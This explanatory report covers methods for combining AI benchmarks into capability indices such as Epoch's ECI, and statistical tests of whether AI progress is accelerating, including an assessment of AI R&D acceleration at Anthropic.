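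These changes are small, but they span a few months at most. Scores on ARC-AGI-3 also seemed barely to move at that age, when the best was 1.5%, but the record passed 60% about three months later. Slow progress by one developer's models also may not mean slow progress by all of them. OpenAI says that GPT-6.2 Astra more than doubled Fable 5.2's pass rate on Harvey LAB-AA v1.1, which appears to be a variant of the same legal test. GPT-6.2 came out eight days after Fable 5.2.

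## Combining benchmarks into one capability index

Most hard benchmarks cover only a short stretch of AI progress. FrontierMath Tier 4, for example, lasted 14 months. Combining many benchmarks into a composite index lets analysts compare systems released years apart. A small invented example shows how the obvious method, averaging each model's scores, goes wrong.

| Model | Easy test | Hard test | Average of tests taken |
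|---|---|---|---|
| Older | 60% | – | 60% |
| Middle | 90% | 25% | 57.5% |
| Newer | – | 75% | 75% |

The average puts the older model above the middle one, although the middle model scored 30 points higher on the only test they share. The middle model's average is lower because it also includes a hard test. Comparing models only on shared tests doesn't help, because the older and newer models have none. Real data have even more gaps. Ho and colleagues collected 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the 6,802 possible combinations.

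Averaging also works poorly when some tests are saturated. If two models score 40% and 60% on a hard test and both score 97% on an old one, averaging cuts the gap between them from 20 points to 10. Dropping the old test restores the gap, but it also lowers the better model's average from 78.5% to 60%, even though the model hasn't changed.

### Putting models and tests on one scale

Examiners have the same problem when students sit different exams. Item response theory solves it by estimating the students' ability and the questions' difficulty together. In a common version, a student's chance of answering a question correctly depends on the gap between the two. Ho and colleagues do the same for AI models and whole benchmarks, by fitting their S-curve to all the benchmarks at once:

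score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−x</sup>)

C is again the model's capability, D the benchmark's difficulty and α the benchmark's slope. With a slope of 1, a model scores 50% when C equals D and 73% when C is one unit higher. The equation doesn't include release dates or training compute, so any steady rise in capability over time would be a finding rather than an assumption.

In log-odds form, the equation becomes α(C − D), so we can solve the example by hand. Suppose both tests have a slope of 1 and the easy test has a difficulty of 0.

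- The older model's 60% on the easy test is 0.4 in log-odds, so its capability is 0.4.
- The middle model's 90% on the same test gives it a capability of 2.2.
- The middle model's 25% on the hard test is −1.1 in log-odds, so that test's difficulty is 2.2 + 1.1, or 3.3.
- The newer model's 75% on the hard test is +1.1, so its capability is 3.3 + 1.1, or 4.4.

The newer model is therefore 4 units ahead of the older one, though they share no test. The equation also predicts the scores missing from the table, which are 5% for the older model on the hard test and 99% for the newer model on the easy one. With those scores included, the averages become 33%, 57.5% and 87%, which is the right order.

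These estimates depend on the middle model's scores. If it had scored 93% on the easy test instead of 90%, the hard test's difficulty and the newer model's capability would both rise by 0.4. The estimates also depend on the slopes. If the hard test had a slope of 2, the newer model's lead over the older one would shrink from 4 units to 2.9. That slope can't be determined from the middle model alone, but it could be with a second model that had different scores on both tests.

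### Fitting the equation to 1,324 scores

The real data leave 255 unknowns, one capability for each of the 179 models and a difficulty and a slope for each of the 38 benchmarks. No set of values reproduces all 1,324 scores exactly, so Ho and colleagues use least squares. A computer searches for the values that minimise

Σ (actual score − predicted score)² + penalty

The regularisation penalty grows with the square of the parameters. Without it, a model with perfect scores on every test it took would have no upper limit on its estimated capability, because a higher value would always fit slightly better. The search takes a few seconds.

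To make sure enough models link the benchmarks, Ho and colleagues left out any model with scores on fewer than four. The fit treats Epoch AI's own runs and outside results alike, although the harnesses often differ.

Scores alone can't determine where the scale starts or how large its units are. Adding 5 to every capability and difficulty leaves the gaps between them unchanged, so the predictions stay the same. Doubling every capability and difficulty while halving every slope also gives the same predictions. The scale therefore needs fixed reference points, just as Celsius uses the freezing and boiling points of water. Ho and colleagues set the difficulty of WinoGrande, an older test of common-sense language understanding, to 0 and its slope to 1. On that scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65.

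The fitted equation explains an average of 71% of the variation in scores on benchmarks with more than 25 results, and 81% on those with more than 40. Some of its errors follow a pattern. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests software repair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher than predicted and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored lower. On GeoBench, which uses images, Gemini models scored higher than predicted and several Claude models scored lower. One number per model can't represent such specialisation, and Ho and colleagues suggest indices with several dimensions as a next step.

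### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI uses this method to compute the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) from a growing collection of benchmark results. An early edition used 1,123 results from 147 models and 39 benchmarks. According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, Google DeepMind paid for the research paper and some DeepMind staff co-wrote it, but Epoch has full rights over the index.

Epoch converts raw capabilities to a more convenient scale with two reference models:

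ECI = 130 + 20 × (C − C<sub>Claude 3.5 Sonnet</sub>) / (C<sub>GPT-5</sub> − C<sub>Claude 3.5 Sonnet</sub>)

The ECI scale sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, both arbitrary numbers. Ho and colleagues put the two models at 1.81 and 2.65 on their own scale, so a gap of 0.84 equals 20 ECI points, and one of their units is about 24 points. Their 1.60 for GPT-4 converts to 125, close to the 125.7 in the early edition. In its launch post, *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, Epoch specifies GPT-5 at medium reasoning effort and says its rough plan is to keep both reference points as new tests arrive.

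Slopes are much smaller on this scale because the units are smaller. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks that have the same difficulty, 145.4, but different slopes.

| Expected result | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Score at ECI 145 | 49% | 48% |
| Score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
| ECI points needed to go from 20% to 80% | About 35 | About 13 |

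ARC-AGI separates models well when their ability is close to its difficulty, because a ten-point increase in ECI then raises the expected score by 47 percentage points. For a model with an ECI of 170, the same formula gives 99% on ARC-AGI and 88% on WeirdML, so WeirdML, where scores rise more gradually with ECI, is more useful at that level.

### What the revision of November 2026 changed

Until November 2026, Epoch's method produced a single best-fitting value for each capability. Álvarez and Barry then replaced it with a Bayesian method, described in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (2026). A Bayesian fit gives a range of values for every parameter and shows how plausible each value is.

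The ECI calculation starts with almost no assumptions about a model's capability, so every value from −50 to 50 on the raw scale is equally likely. A sampling program then draws thousands of sets of values for all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes, drawing sets more often when they make the recorded scores more probable. A model's published ECI is its average over these draws, and the middle 90% of the draws form its credible interval.

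To judge how probable a score is, the method needs to know how far scores typically stray from their expected values. Epoch AI uses a beta distribution, a curve confined between 0 and 1, and gives it a standard deviation of

2σ<sub>b</sub> × √(μ(1 − μ))

Here μ is the expected score and σ<sub>b</sub> is the benchmark's noise at an expected score of 50%. The program estimates the noise separately for each benchmark, so a noisier benchmark has less influence on the index.

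To be included, a model now needs four scores between 10% and 90%, where scores are more informative. Once it qualifies, its scores outside that range also count. Previously, four scores of any size were enough. The raw scale is now set by requiring the benchmarks' difficulties to add up to zero and their slopes to multiply to one, rather than by a single reference benchmark such as WinoGrande.

Epoch then rescales each draw so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Their scores therefore show no uncertainty, even though their abilities aren't known exactly. Any error in the estimated gap between them affects the other models' scores, and the effect is larger for models further from these two. For example, if the true raw gap is 5% smaller than the estimate, a model scored at 174 should be at about 176.

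Epoch AI can also use the draws to estimate the probability that one model is more capable than another, by counting the share in which the first model scores higher. It gives GPT-6 Astra a 72% probability of being more capable than Claude Opus 5.5 and a 99% probability for Claude Fable 5.1. Checking whether two models' intervals overlap is a cruder test, because some errors affect both models in the same way. If a draw overestimates a test's difficulty, two models that did well on it will both score higher, and the difference between them may barely change.

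Published scores changed little, with an average shift of about 1 point among models stronger than GPT-4. Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest score in the new edition at 174, ahead of Astra at 169.

Even so, mixing editions can distort the pace of progress. Jaeho Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, an article from before the revision, gives Astra a score of 166. Comparing that score with Fable 5.2's 174 suggests a gain of 8 points, but the gain within the November edition is 5. The extra 3 points equal more than two months of progress at the frontier's recent pace of 14 points a year. The new method may not account for all 3 points, because every new result changes the whole fit, including the scores of models whose own results stay the same.

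The new method models scores with a beta distribution, which can't produce exactly 100%, so Epoch replaces perfect scores with 99.9% before fitting. Tim H (2026), in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, objects that this choice affects the index.

If a model's only result is a perfect score on a benchmark with a slope of 0.1 and noise of 10 points, then under the formula the model's most likely capability depends heavily on the replacement value.

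| Value that replaces 100% | Most likely capability above the benchmark's difficulty |
|---|---|
| 99% | 36 ECI points |
| 99.9% | 44 ECI points |
| 99.99% | 49 ECI points |

A real model's estimate also depends on its other scores, so the actual effect is smaller. It probably matters most for the newest models, which have perfect scores on the most benchmarks. The choice between 99.9% and 99.99% barely changes a least-squares fit, because least squares measures errors in percentage points and the two values differ by less than a tenth of a point. The revision therefore improved the uncertainty estimates but made the index more sensitive to scores near 100%.

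### Weighted averages and human votes

Artificial Analysis takes a simpler approach in its Intelligence Index, which is a weighted average of test scores. If s is the score on a test and w is the weight the firm gives it, the index is

Σ w × s, with weights that add up to 1

A point on this index is easy to understand, and anyone with the scores and weights can recompute it. But comparisons between models are fair only if every model takes every test, and changing the tests changes the scale. GPT-6 Astra scored 61 on version 4.1.1 and 53 on version 4.3. In a hypothetical index of four equally weighted tests, a model that scores 95%, 70%, 50% and 29% averages 61%. If a harder test on which the model scores 63% replaces the one at 95%, its average drops to 53%. The ECI would avoid most of that drop because it accounts for the new test's estimated difficulty.

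Reports in November 2026 put Claude Fable 5.2 at 65, but readers need to know the index version to tell whether that is 4 or 12 points above Astra. thezvi reports in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that OpenAI's launch charts for GPT-6.2 used version 5.0.1 by late November. Scores also depend on reasoning effort. Fable 5.2 led the index at its maximum setting but tied with its rivals at 62 on "xhigh".

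Elo ratings from human votes, such as Arena's, have more in common with the ECI, because they use the same S-curve but compare models with each other instead of with benchmarks. Votes can also cover tasks such as writing, which no program can mark reliably. The forum post *General capability* says Elo's unit has a concrete meaning, the chance of winning. But this is only the chance of beating another model, and it doesn't show whether the winner can do any particular task.

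Epoch leaves Elo-style tests out of the ECI because its equation needs scores between 0 and 1. (A rival measure, log-perplexity, avoids tasks altogether and records how well a model predicts held-out text.)

### How the choice of tests shapes the index

An index made up mostly of mathematics tests measures mostly mathematical ability. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that their 38 benchmarks are probably skewed towards mathematics and reasoning and cover only part of the work that has economic value. They say anyone can refit the equation to different tests, or give more weight to those they trust, as long as enough models have been tested on several of them.

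The choice can change which model ranks first. Jaeho Lee compares the general index with Epoch's versions for mathematics and software engineering, all from before the revision.

| Index | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| General | 166 | 164 |
| Software engineering | 164 | 167 |

Astra also set a record of 170 on the mathematics version. Someone who used the general index to choose a model for programming would pick the wrong one, though a gap of 2 or 3 points is small compared with the usual uncertainty.

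Anthropic has adapted Epoch AI's code and added hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, according to a third-party summary of Epoch's work. Few results connect the internal benchmarks to the public ones, so Anthropic's scores aren't comparable with Epoch's, even though both use the same kind of equation.

Splitting a benchmark also changes the index. Suppose a model's mathematics score implies an ECI of 160 and its equally precise coding score implies 150. The combined estimate is 155. If someone divides the mathematics test into two similar halves and enters them separately, the estimate rises to about 157, even though the model has answered the same questions. Ho and colleagues acknowledge this flaw and say the remedy is to fit the equation to individual questions, as is normal in item response theory, but only average scores are available for many benchmarks.

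The Bayesian revision only partly solves the problem. If a test is split in half and each half is noisier than the whole, the revision will estimate more noise for each half and give it less weight. But a model that is unusually good at mathematics will score higher than predicted on both halves of a mathematics test, and the fit counts those results as two independent pieces of evidence. Epoch lists the old and corrected versions of FrontierMath separately, which creates the same risk for any model with scores on both.

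The difficulty of the newest benchmarks is probably overestimated, which can also distort the index. If the best models all score 2%, a slope of 0.1 puts the benchmark's difficulty 39 points above them, while a slope of 0.2 puts it only 19 points above. We can't tell from such low scores which slope is right. If a model later scores 50%, that result alone would imply a gain of 39 points with the first slope or 19 with the second. Overestimated difficulty can therefore exaggerate the gains implied by the first good results on a new benchmark, until enough strong models have taken it to correct the estimate.

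Developers can also influence the index, since they tend to publish their best results. Epoch AI's *FAQ* says that Epoch's own runs and independent leaderboards reduce this bias because they report scores whether or not they are flattering. They don't correct for developers training a model specifically for the tests, and Epoch concedes that the index may overestimate such models.

### What one point means

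Epoch AI says ECI scores are meaningful only for comparing models, and that a 10-point gain should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. The most direct way to understand a gain is to look at what models with different scores can do. These are some results from the early edition of the index.

| Model | ECI | GSM8K (school mathematics) | OTIS Mock AIME | FrontierMath Tiers 1–3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
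| LLaMA-13B | 100.6 | 21% | – | – |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 118.3 | 74% | – | – |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 125.7 | 92% | 1% | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 130.0 | – | 7% | 1% |
| o1-mini (high effort) | 136.8 | – | 47% | 1% |
| o3-mini (high effort) | 140.5 | – | 77% | 11% |
| GPT-5 (medium effort) | 150.0 | – | 87% | 25% |

The 10-point rise in ECI from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to o3-mini corresponded to a gain of 70 percentage points on the AIME problems, while the next 10 ECI points corresponded to a gain of only 10 percentage points. The index doesn't predict individual scores exactly. Claude Opus 4.1 without extended thinking and o3-mini at medium effort both had an ECI of 138.6, but Opus 4.1 solved 40% of the AIME problems and o3-mini solved 64%.

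Whether the points really are equal steps is harder to settle. *General capability* compares the ECI to IQ, whose intervals also come from modelling assumptions. The mathematics supports this objection. Replace every capability C with C′ = e<sup>C</sup> and every difficulty D with D′ = e<sup>D</sup>, and the equation becomes

score = 1 / (1 + (D′/C′)<sup>α</sup>)

A capability index can be replaced by its exponential without changing the scores it predicts, provided the formula linking capability to scores is adjusted to match. No benchmark result could therefore favour one version over the other. Models keep their ranking, but gains that were equal on the original scale may be unequal on the new one. For example, a model family that gains one unit a year on the original scale grows exponentially on the new one. Treating equal steps on the index as equal gains in capability is thus a convention,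 and any claim that progress is accelerating depends on the scale chosen.

Linking the index to human working time gives its points a more tangible meaning. Ho and colleagues took the models whose time horizons Kwa and colleagues had measured, fitted a line to about 60% of them and kept the rest to check it. The result was

time horizon in minutes = exp(3.69 × C − 4.58)

with an R² of 0.85, meaning that capability explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon. The formula gives about 4 minutes for GPT-4 and 3 hours for GPT-5. The horizon doubles with every 0.19 units of capability, or about 4.5 ECI points. Epoch's own rule of thumb, from when the index came out, is 5 points per doubling.

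A high R² is weaker evidence of agreement here than it seems. Newer models tend to have both higher capability scores and longer time horizons, so the two measures would correlate strongly even if they often ranked models from the same month differently.

The formula is also risky to apply beyond the models used to fit it. Fable 5.2 is 24 points above GPT-5. At 5 points per doubling, its time horizon would be about 84 hours, and at 4.5 points it would be about 120. Either figure suggests that the model can take over weeks of skilled work. But *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested both models and four others on tasks from Epoch's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, although Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra had the two highest scores on the index.

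## Measuring the growth of an index and testing for acceleration

Once every model has a capability score, an analyst can plot the models that set a record on release and fit a line through them. The slope of the line is the growth rate, and a rising slope means acceleration. But few models set records, so the result depends heavily on the starting date, the type of curve and the scale.

The scores below all come from the data that Epoch AI used on 1 September 2026, so no change of edition distorts them.

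| Took the lead | Developer | Records set | ECI at last record | Days in the lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | OpenAI | GPT-4 | 126.2 | 352 |
| February 2024 | Anthropic | Claude 3 Opus | 126.5 | 40 |
| April 2024 | OpenAI | GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o | 128.8 | 72 |
| June 2024 | Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 130.0 | 84 |
| September 2024 | OpenAI | o1-mini, o1 | 142.7 | 200 |
| March 2025 | Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 144.6 | 16 |
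| April 2025 | OpenAI | o3, o3-pro, GPT-5, GPT-5 Pro | 150.3 | 216 |
| November 2025 | Google | Gemini 3 Pro | 153.1 | 23 |
| December 2025 | OpenAI | GPT-5.2 Pro, GPT-5.3 Codex, GPT-5.4 Pro, GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.7 | 180 |
| June 2026 | Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | Still leading |

From GPT-4 to Fable 5, the record rose 36.3 points in 3.2 years, or 11.2 points a year. The lead changed nine times, but OpenAI held it for 86% of that time. Some of the leads were too small to mean much. For example, Fable 5 beat GPT-5.5 Pro by 0.8 points, while the 90% confidence interval for each model extends about 3 points either way.

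The average of 11.2 points does not show that the pace changed. Epoch AI fits one line to record-setting reasoning models and another to record-setting non-reasoning models. The reasoning line rises 14 points a year from September 2024, and the non-reasoning line rises 6 points a year from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 (February 2025). When o1-mini came out, the reasoning line was already 4.7 points above the other, which is about nine months of progress at the slower rate.

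The slower trend, for non-reasoning models, also accelerated in 2024. The best score among these models rose by 3 points a year from GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, then by 11 points a year up to GPT-4.5. Reasoning training may therefore not be the whole explanation for faster progress.

### Fitting a line with a bend

A common test for acceleration compares a single straight line with one that bends at some date τ:

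index = a + b × t + d × max(0, t − τ)

The slope is b before the bend and b + d after it. A computer tries many values of τ and keeps the one with the smallest sum of squared errors.

Suppose an index scores 100, 105, 110, 120 and 130 in successive years. The best straight line rises 7.5 points a year and misses the middle score by 3 points. A line that bends in the third year, from 5 points a year to 10, fits exactly. But a bent line always fits at least as well as a straight one, because the straight line is the special case where d is zero. The test therefore needs a penalty for the extra flexibility. The Akaike information criterion (AIC) is one such measure:

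AIC = n × ln(RSS / n) + 2k

Here n is the number of scores, RSS is the sum of squared errors and k is the number of fitted parameters, two for the straight line and four for the bent one. A lower AIC is better.

Epoch AI applied this test to 17 record scores from December 2021 to November 2025, trying 5,000 possible dates for the bend. The line fitted best with a bend at 8 April 2024, growing 8.3 points a year before that date and 15.5 after it, a ratio of 1.85. Adding the bend lowered the AIC from 48.8 to 43.6, which favours the bent line by a factor of e<sup>2.6</sup>, or 13.5. A criterion with a stricter penalty for extra parameters favoured it by a factor of 5.7.

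Resampling the data gave 90% intervals of 1.3 to 3.1 for the ratio and March 2023 to August 2024 for the date. The data support some speed-up but only weakly constrain its size and timing.

Ho and colleagues used a similar test on their own capability scale. They found growth of 0.352 units a year (about 8 ECI points) before spring 2024 and 0.689 units a year (about 16 points) afterward. The ratio was about 1.95, just below the 2 they required to call it an acceleration.

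The test also gives frequent false alarms. On simulated data in which progress never sped up, it detected an acceleration 38% of the time on average. Even if the test caught every real acceleration, a positive result would multiply the odds that progress had really sped up by only 1 / 0.38, or 2.6. That would raise a 50% probability to 72%.

The choice of early data also changes the ratio. In the scores behind the April 2024 bend, the record rose from 104.0 for Google's Gopher in December 2021 to 118.6 for GPT-3.5 three months later, and to 125.8 for GPT-4 in March 2023. It then gained 1.5 points in the 13 months to GPT-4 Turbo. The earlier slope of 8.3 averages this rapid rise and the slow growth that followed. Comparing the later pace with those 13 months alone would show a speed-up of more than tenfold.

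Scores for models from before 2023 are very uncertain, however, and GPT-3.5's interval runs from 104 to 122. Epoch AI reports that leaving these models out doesn't substantially change its conclusions.

One date in the data also looks wrong. The 17 records include a score of 132.3 for Gemini 1.5 Pro in May 2024, but in the September 2026 data, the May version scores 127.2 and a later version, from September 2024, scores 132.7. Without the 132.3, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 130 in June becomes a record. Refitting the line then moves the bend to about 10 May 2024 and raises the ratio to almost 2, so the apparent error had little effect.

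### Judging curves on later data

A flexible curve can fit past scores closely and still predict the next ones badly. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) therefore fitted eight curves to early results and measured each curve's error on later results. It then added one observation to the early set and repeated the process. The main measure was the error over the following six months.

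The curves ranged from a straight line to a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date. The researchers applied them to four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of the time horizon, an index of mathematics tests, and an index based on WeirdML V2, a test in which models write machine-learning code.

They also prepared the data in four ways. In one version they kept only the records, and in another they drew a straight line between successive records and took a value for every day. Using daily values prevents periods with many releases from counting more than periods with few. The main conclusions were the same in all four versions.

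Growth accelerated on three of the four measures. Overall, separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models predicted the measures best. There was a sudden jump from the non-reasoning line to the reasoning line, which rose two to three times as fast. Several smoothly accelerating curves did nearly as well on individual measures, so the exact form of growth is unknown.

The three results are not fully independent, because the ECI and the mathematics index share several tests. The best-performing statistical model also benefits from hindsight, because its line through reasoning models could be fitted only after those models existed, and the researchers already knew that they had changed the trend.

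On WeirdML V2, a single straight line gave the best predictions. Models get only five attempts on this benchmark and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that recent training has not focused on such conditions. The data also include only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so a change of pace could easily have gone undetected.

### A step, a faster rate or continuing acceleration

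If reasoning models had brought only a one-off step, growth should have returned to its old rate of 6 points a year. Starting from the reasoning line in September 2024, that rate gives about 148 for June 2026. The actual record was 162.5, so a step alone can't explain the change.

The public record fits a lasting faster rate much better than continued acceleration. The record rose 14.8 points a year from o1-mini to GPT-5 and 14.9 from GPT-5 to Fable 5. If acceleration had continued, the second figure should have been clearly higher.

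The newest models make it slightly less clear whether growth is accelerating. GPT-6 Astra scored 166 before the November 2026 revision of the index, close to the 165.3 that the reasoning line gives for its release date. In the revised edition, Fable 5.2 scored 5 points above Astra only two to three months later, a gain that would take just over four months at 14 points a year. But o1 scored 6 points above o1-mini after three months, and no lasting acceleration followed.

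Alternatively, the faster growth may be real but limited to certain kinds of work. The three measures that sped up mostly test programming and mathematics, which developers have targeted and where a program can check the answers. An index built from such tests would rise faster even if progress on other work had not sped up.

WeirdML V2 doesn't fit this explanation well, because a program can also score its tasks, yet its trend is steady. This suggests that the speed-up may also depend on how closely a test resembles the conditions in which models train, including access to tools and repeated attempts.

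### How the scale changes the answer

By Epoch's rule of thumb, the time horizon doubles with every 5 ECI points, so steady growth of 14 points a year would double it every 4.3 months. The table starts from GPT-5's score and the 3-hour horizon that Ho and colleagues' formula gives for it.

| | Start | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECI | 150 | 164 | 178 |
| Points gained in the year | – | 14 | 14 |
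| Time horizon | 3 hours | 21 hours | 145 hours |
| Hours gained in the year | – | 18 | 124 |

Progress is constant in index points and accelerates sharply in hours.

Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* converts the jump from Claude Opus 4.6 to Claude Mythos Preview, released two months later, into 2.86 doublings of time horizon, which would raise Opus 4.6's 12 hours to 87. The conversion makes the jump easier to imagine but much less precise, because Opus 4.6's confidence interval runs from 5 to 66 hours, and the same multiplication gives anything from 36 to about 480.

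Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* describes a common expectation that time horizons will eventually grow faster than exponentially, which means their doubling time would shrink. A model that can plan and correct its errors over several weeks may need few new skills to work for several months. If so, the relation between the ECI and the time horizon would change, and the index could rise at a steady rate while the doubling time kept getting shorter.

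A sudden change in the growth rate is less sensitive to the choice of scale than a gradual one. Suppose growth jumps from 8 points a year to 16 on a single day. Any smooth new scale stretches progress just before and just after that day by the same factor, so growth still doubles at that moment. A smooth change of scale can make steady growth look like gradual acceleration, but it can't create a sudden jump in the growth rate. However, 17 noisy scores are too few to distinguish a sudden change from a gradual one.

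### Acceleration at Anthropic

Anthropic's version of the index is called the AECI. Todd's best guess is that it includes more coding and agent tasks, while Epoch's index depends more on mathematics at the high end. Anthropic fits a line to its record-setting models and compares the slope in a recent period with the earlier slope.

A line fitted to eight models through Opus 4.6 rises about 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above that line, or about five months ahead of it. Opus 4.7 came out later but was only 1.0 point above the line, and it didn't affect the slope comparison because it set no record.

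A single strong model can make such a comparison misleading. Suppose an index grows 14 points a year, except for one 6-point jump when a strong model is released. Six months after the jump, the index has gained 13 points, equivalent to 26 a year, so the ratio of the new rate to the old is 1.9. The ratio falls to 1.4 after one year and 1.2 after two. If growth had instead sped up permanently, the ratio would stay high.

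Anthropic's ratio has risen in successive reports. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the company estimated at least 1.5 when it released Opus 5.5 and about 1.7 in its document on the Haiku model. METR's estimate in November 2026 was 1.9.

That estimate comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. METR worked with Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models and data on training and computing, and METR conducted about 15 interviews with staff.

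METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. As quoted by thezvi, METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The AECI alone gives an estimate of 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR's comparison period starts just before the April 2024 acceleration that Epoch found, so this would be a further speed-up.

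This result depends heavily on the unreleased models. With public models alone, thezvi says, one could argue that progress jumped at Mythos and otherwise continued at its old pace. The newer internal models make that argument much harder to defend. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* identifies three of them, whose training ended between July and October 2026.

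Including internal models also requires dating all models the same way. Suppose an index gains 27 points in a year, but the last model has just finished training and would be released two months later. If the earlier models are dated by release, the comparable rate is 27 points in 14 months, or about 23 a year. If the earlier rate was 14 points a year, the ratio of the new rate to the earlier one drops from 1.9 to about 1.7.

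Epoch's public scores allow a partial check. Anthropic's best score rose 12.9 points a year from Claude 3 Opus to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025. It then rose 22.4 points a year, or 1.7 times as fast, up to Fable 5 in June 2026. But it did not rise again that summer, so extending the second period to 1 September lowers the ratio to 1.3.

Part of that gain also came from catching up, since Sonnet 4.5 was 3 points behind GPT-5, while Fable 5 led the field. One developer can therefore speed up without the overall frontier doing the same, and the frontier rose steadily during those months. The two results are compatible, though the public data can't confirm METR's estimate for the internal models.

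METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Infobae reports that METR attributes about 80% of the current speed-up to the use of AI in research but stresses that this share is very uncertain. If the share means 80% of the extra 0.9, Anthropic would have progressed at about 1.2 times its old rate without using AI in research.

Staff gave far higher figures for their own work. The Indian Express reported that, in informal polls, users of the most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence. Respondents put little effort into their answers, and a researcher who writes code much faster may still have to wait for experiments to finish.

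METR also warns that the index contains easily checked tasks and may overstate the real improvement. It adds that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. Outsiders can't examine much of the other evidence, because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepts that this makes the work harder to check. He says in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that publishing the causes could show other developers how to go faster.

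Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) write that public models are becoming harder to assess as well (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's update of 20 November). When the best models solve nearly every old task, the slope at the top of an index depends on a few new tests, whose difficulty estimates are the least certain.

The size of the ratio matters for Anthropic's safety policy. The policy sets a threshold at twice the fastest sustained rate of progress from before AI contributed much to the research, and the acceleration must also plausibly come from AI doing that research (Cotra, 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). Anthropic has said in a filing for its stock-market listing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold.

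Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, thinks Anthropic has already crossed it. The AECI estimate is too imprecise to confirm this or rule it out, because its interval of 1.5 to 2.8 includes values well below and well above 2. The policy uses the fastest earlier rate as its baseline, so if Anthropic ever sustained a faster pace than its average from March 2024 to October 2025, the relevant ratio would be below 1.9.

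## Comparing the speed of progress across domains

Most of the evidence for faster progress comes from programming and mathematics. To find out whether AI is improving as quickly at other work, an analyst has to compare domains on a common scale, over the same dates, from similar starting levels and with the same models. Ignoring any one of these conditions can reverse the result, as two invented tests show.

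| Test | Score in 2025 | Score in 2026 | Gain in points | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 40% | 70% | 30 | 1.25 |
| Computer use | 2% | 20% | 18 | 2.51 |

Coding improved more in percentage points, but computer use gained twice as much in log-odds. Log-odds gains are still not fully comparable across tests, because each equals the gain in ability multiplied by the test's slope. If the computer-use test's slope is three times as steep as the coding test's, ability rose more in coding (1.25 units) than in computer use (0.84 units).

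Mismatched dates can do the same with real data. The Decoder reports an estimate by Lyptus Research that time horizons for hacking tasks have doubled every 5.7 months since 2024 and every 9.8 months since 2019. For software tasks, METR (2026) reports a doubling time of 196 days, or 6.4 months, since 2019. Comparing the hacking figure since 2024 with the software figure since 2019 makes hacking look faster. Since 2019, however, software has improved about one and a half times as fast as hacking.

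Epoch AI's separate indices for mathematics, software and cyber tasks can't show which domain is improving faster. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* explains that each is scaled to rise at the same overall pace as the general index. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150 on all of them, so the mathematics and software indices would both show a 20-point gain between those models even if mathematical ability had grown twice as much as coding ability. The indices can still show that a model is unusually good at mathematics, or that it made a one-off jump.

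### Speeds measured in human working time

The broadest comparison so far is METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), which estimated time horizons from nine existing benchmarks. Leaving guessing aside, it assumes that

chance of success = σ(β × log₂(h / t))

where h is the model's time horizon, t is the time a person needs for the task, and β measures how much harder longer tasks are. With β at 0.6, a model with a one-hour horizon completes half of all one-hour tasks and 35% of two-hour tasks.

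Many leaderboards publish only an overall score, which is not enough to determine both h and β. In those cases METR assumed a β of 0.6, the average on its own software tasks. This assumption considerably affects the estimated growth in a model's horizon. If a model's score on one-hour tasks rises from 50% to 80%, its horizon has doubled 2.3 times with a β of 0.6, but only 1.2 times with a β of 1.2.

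Horizons for science questions, mathematics contests and programming were all roughly 50 to 200 minutes or more, and doubled every two to six months. Horizons for computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew at a similar rate, which put computer use about two years behind. (A 50-fold gap is 5.6 doublings, or 23 months at four months each.) Scores on OSWorld and SWE-bench Verified also rose at similar rates, both gaining about 1.7 in log-odds a year up to late 2025, though harnesses differed.

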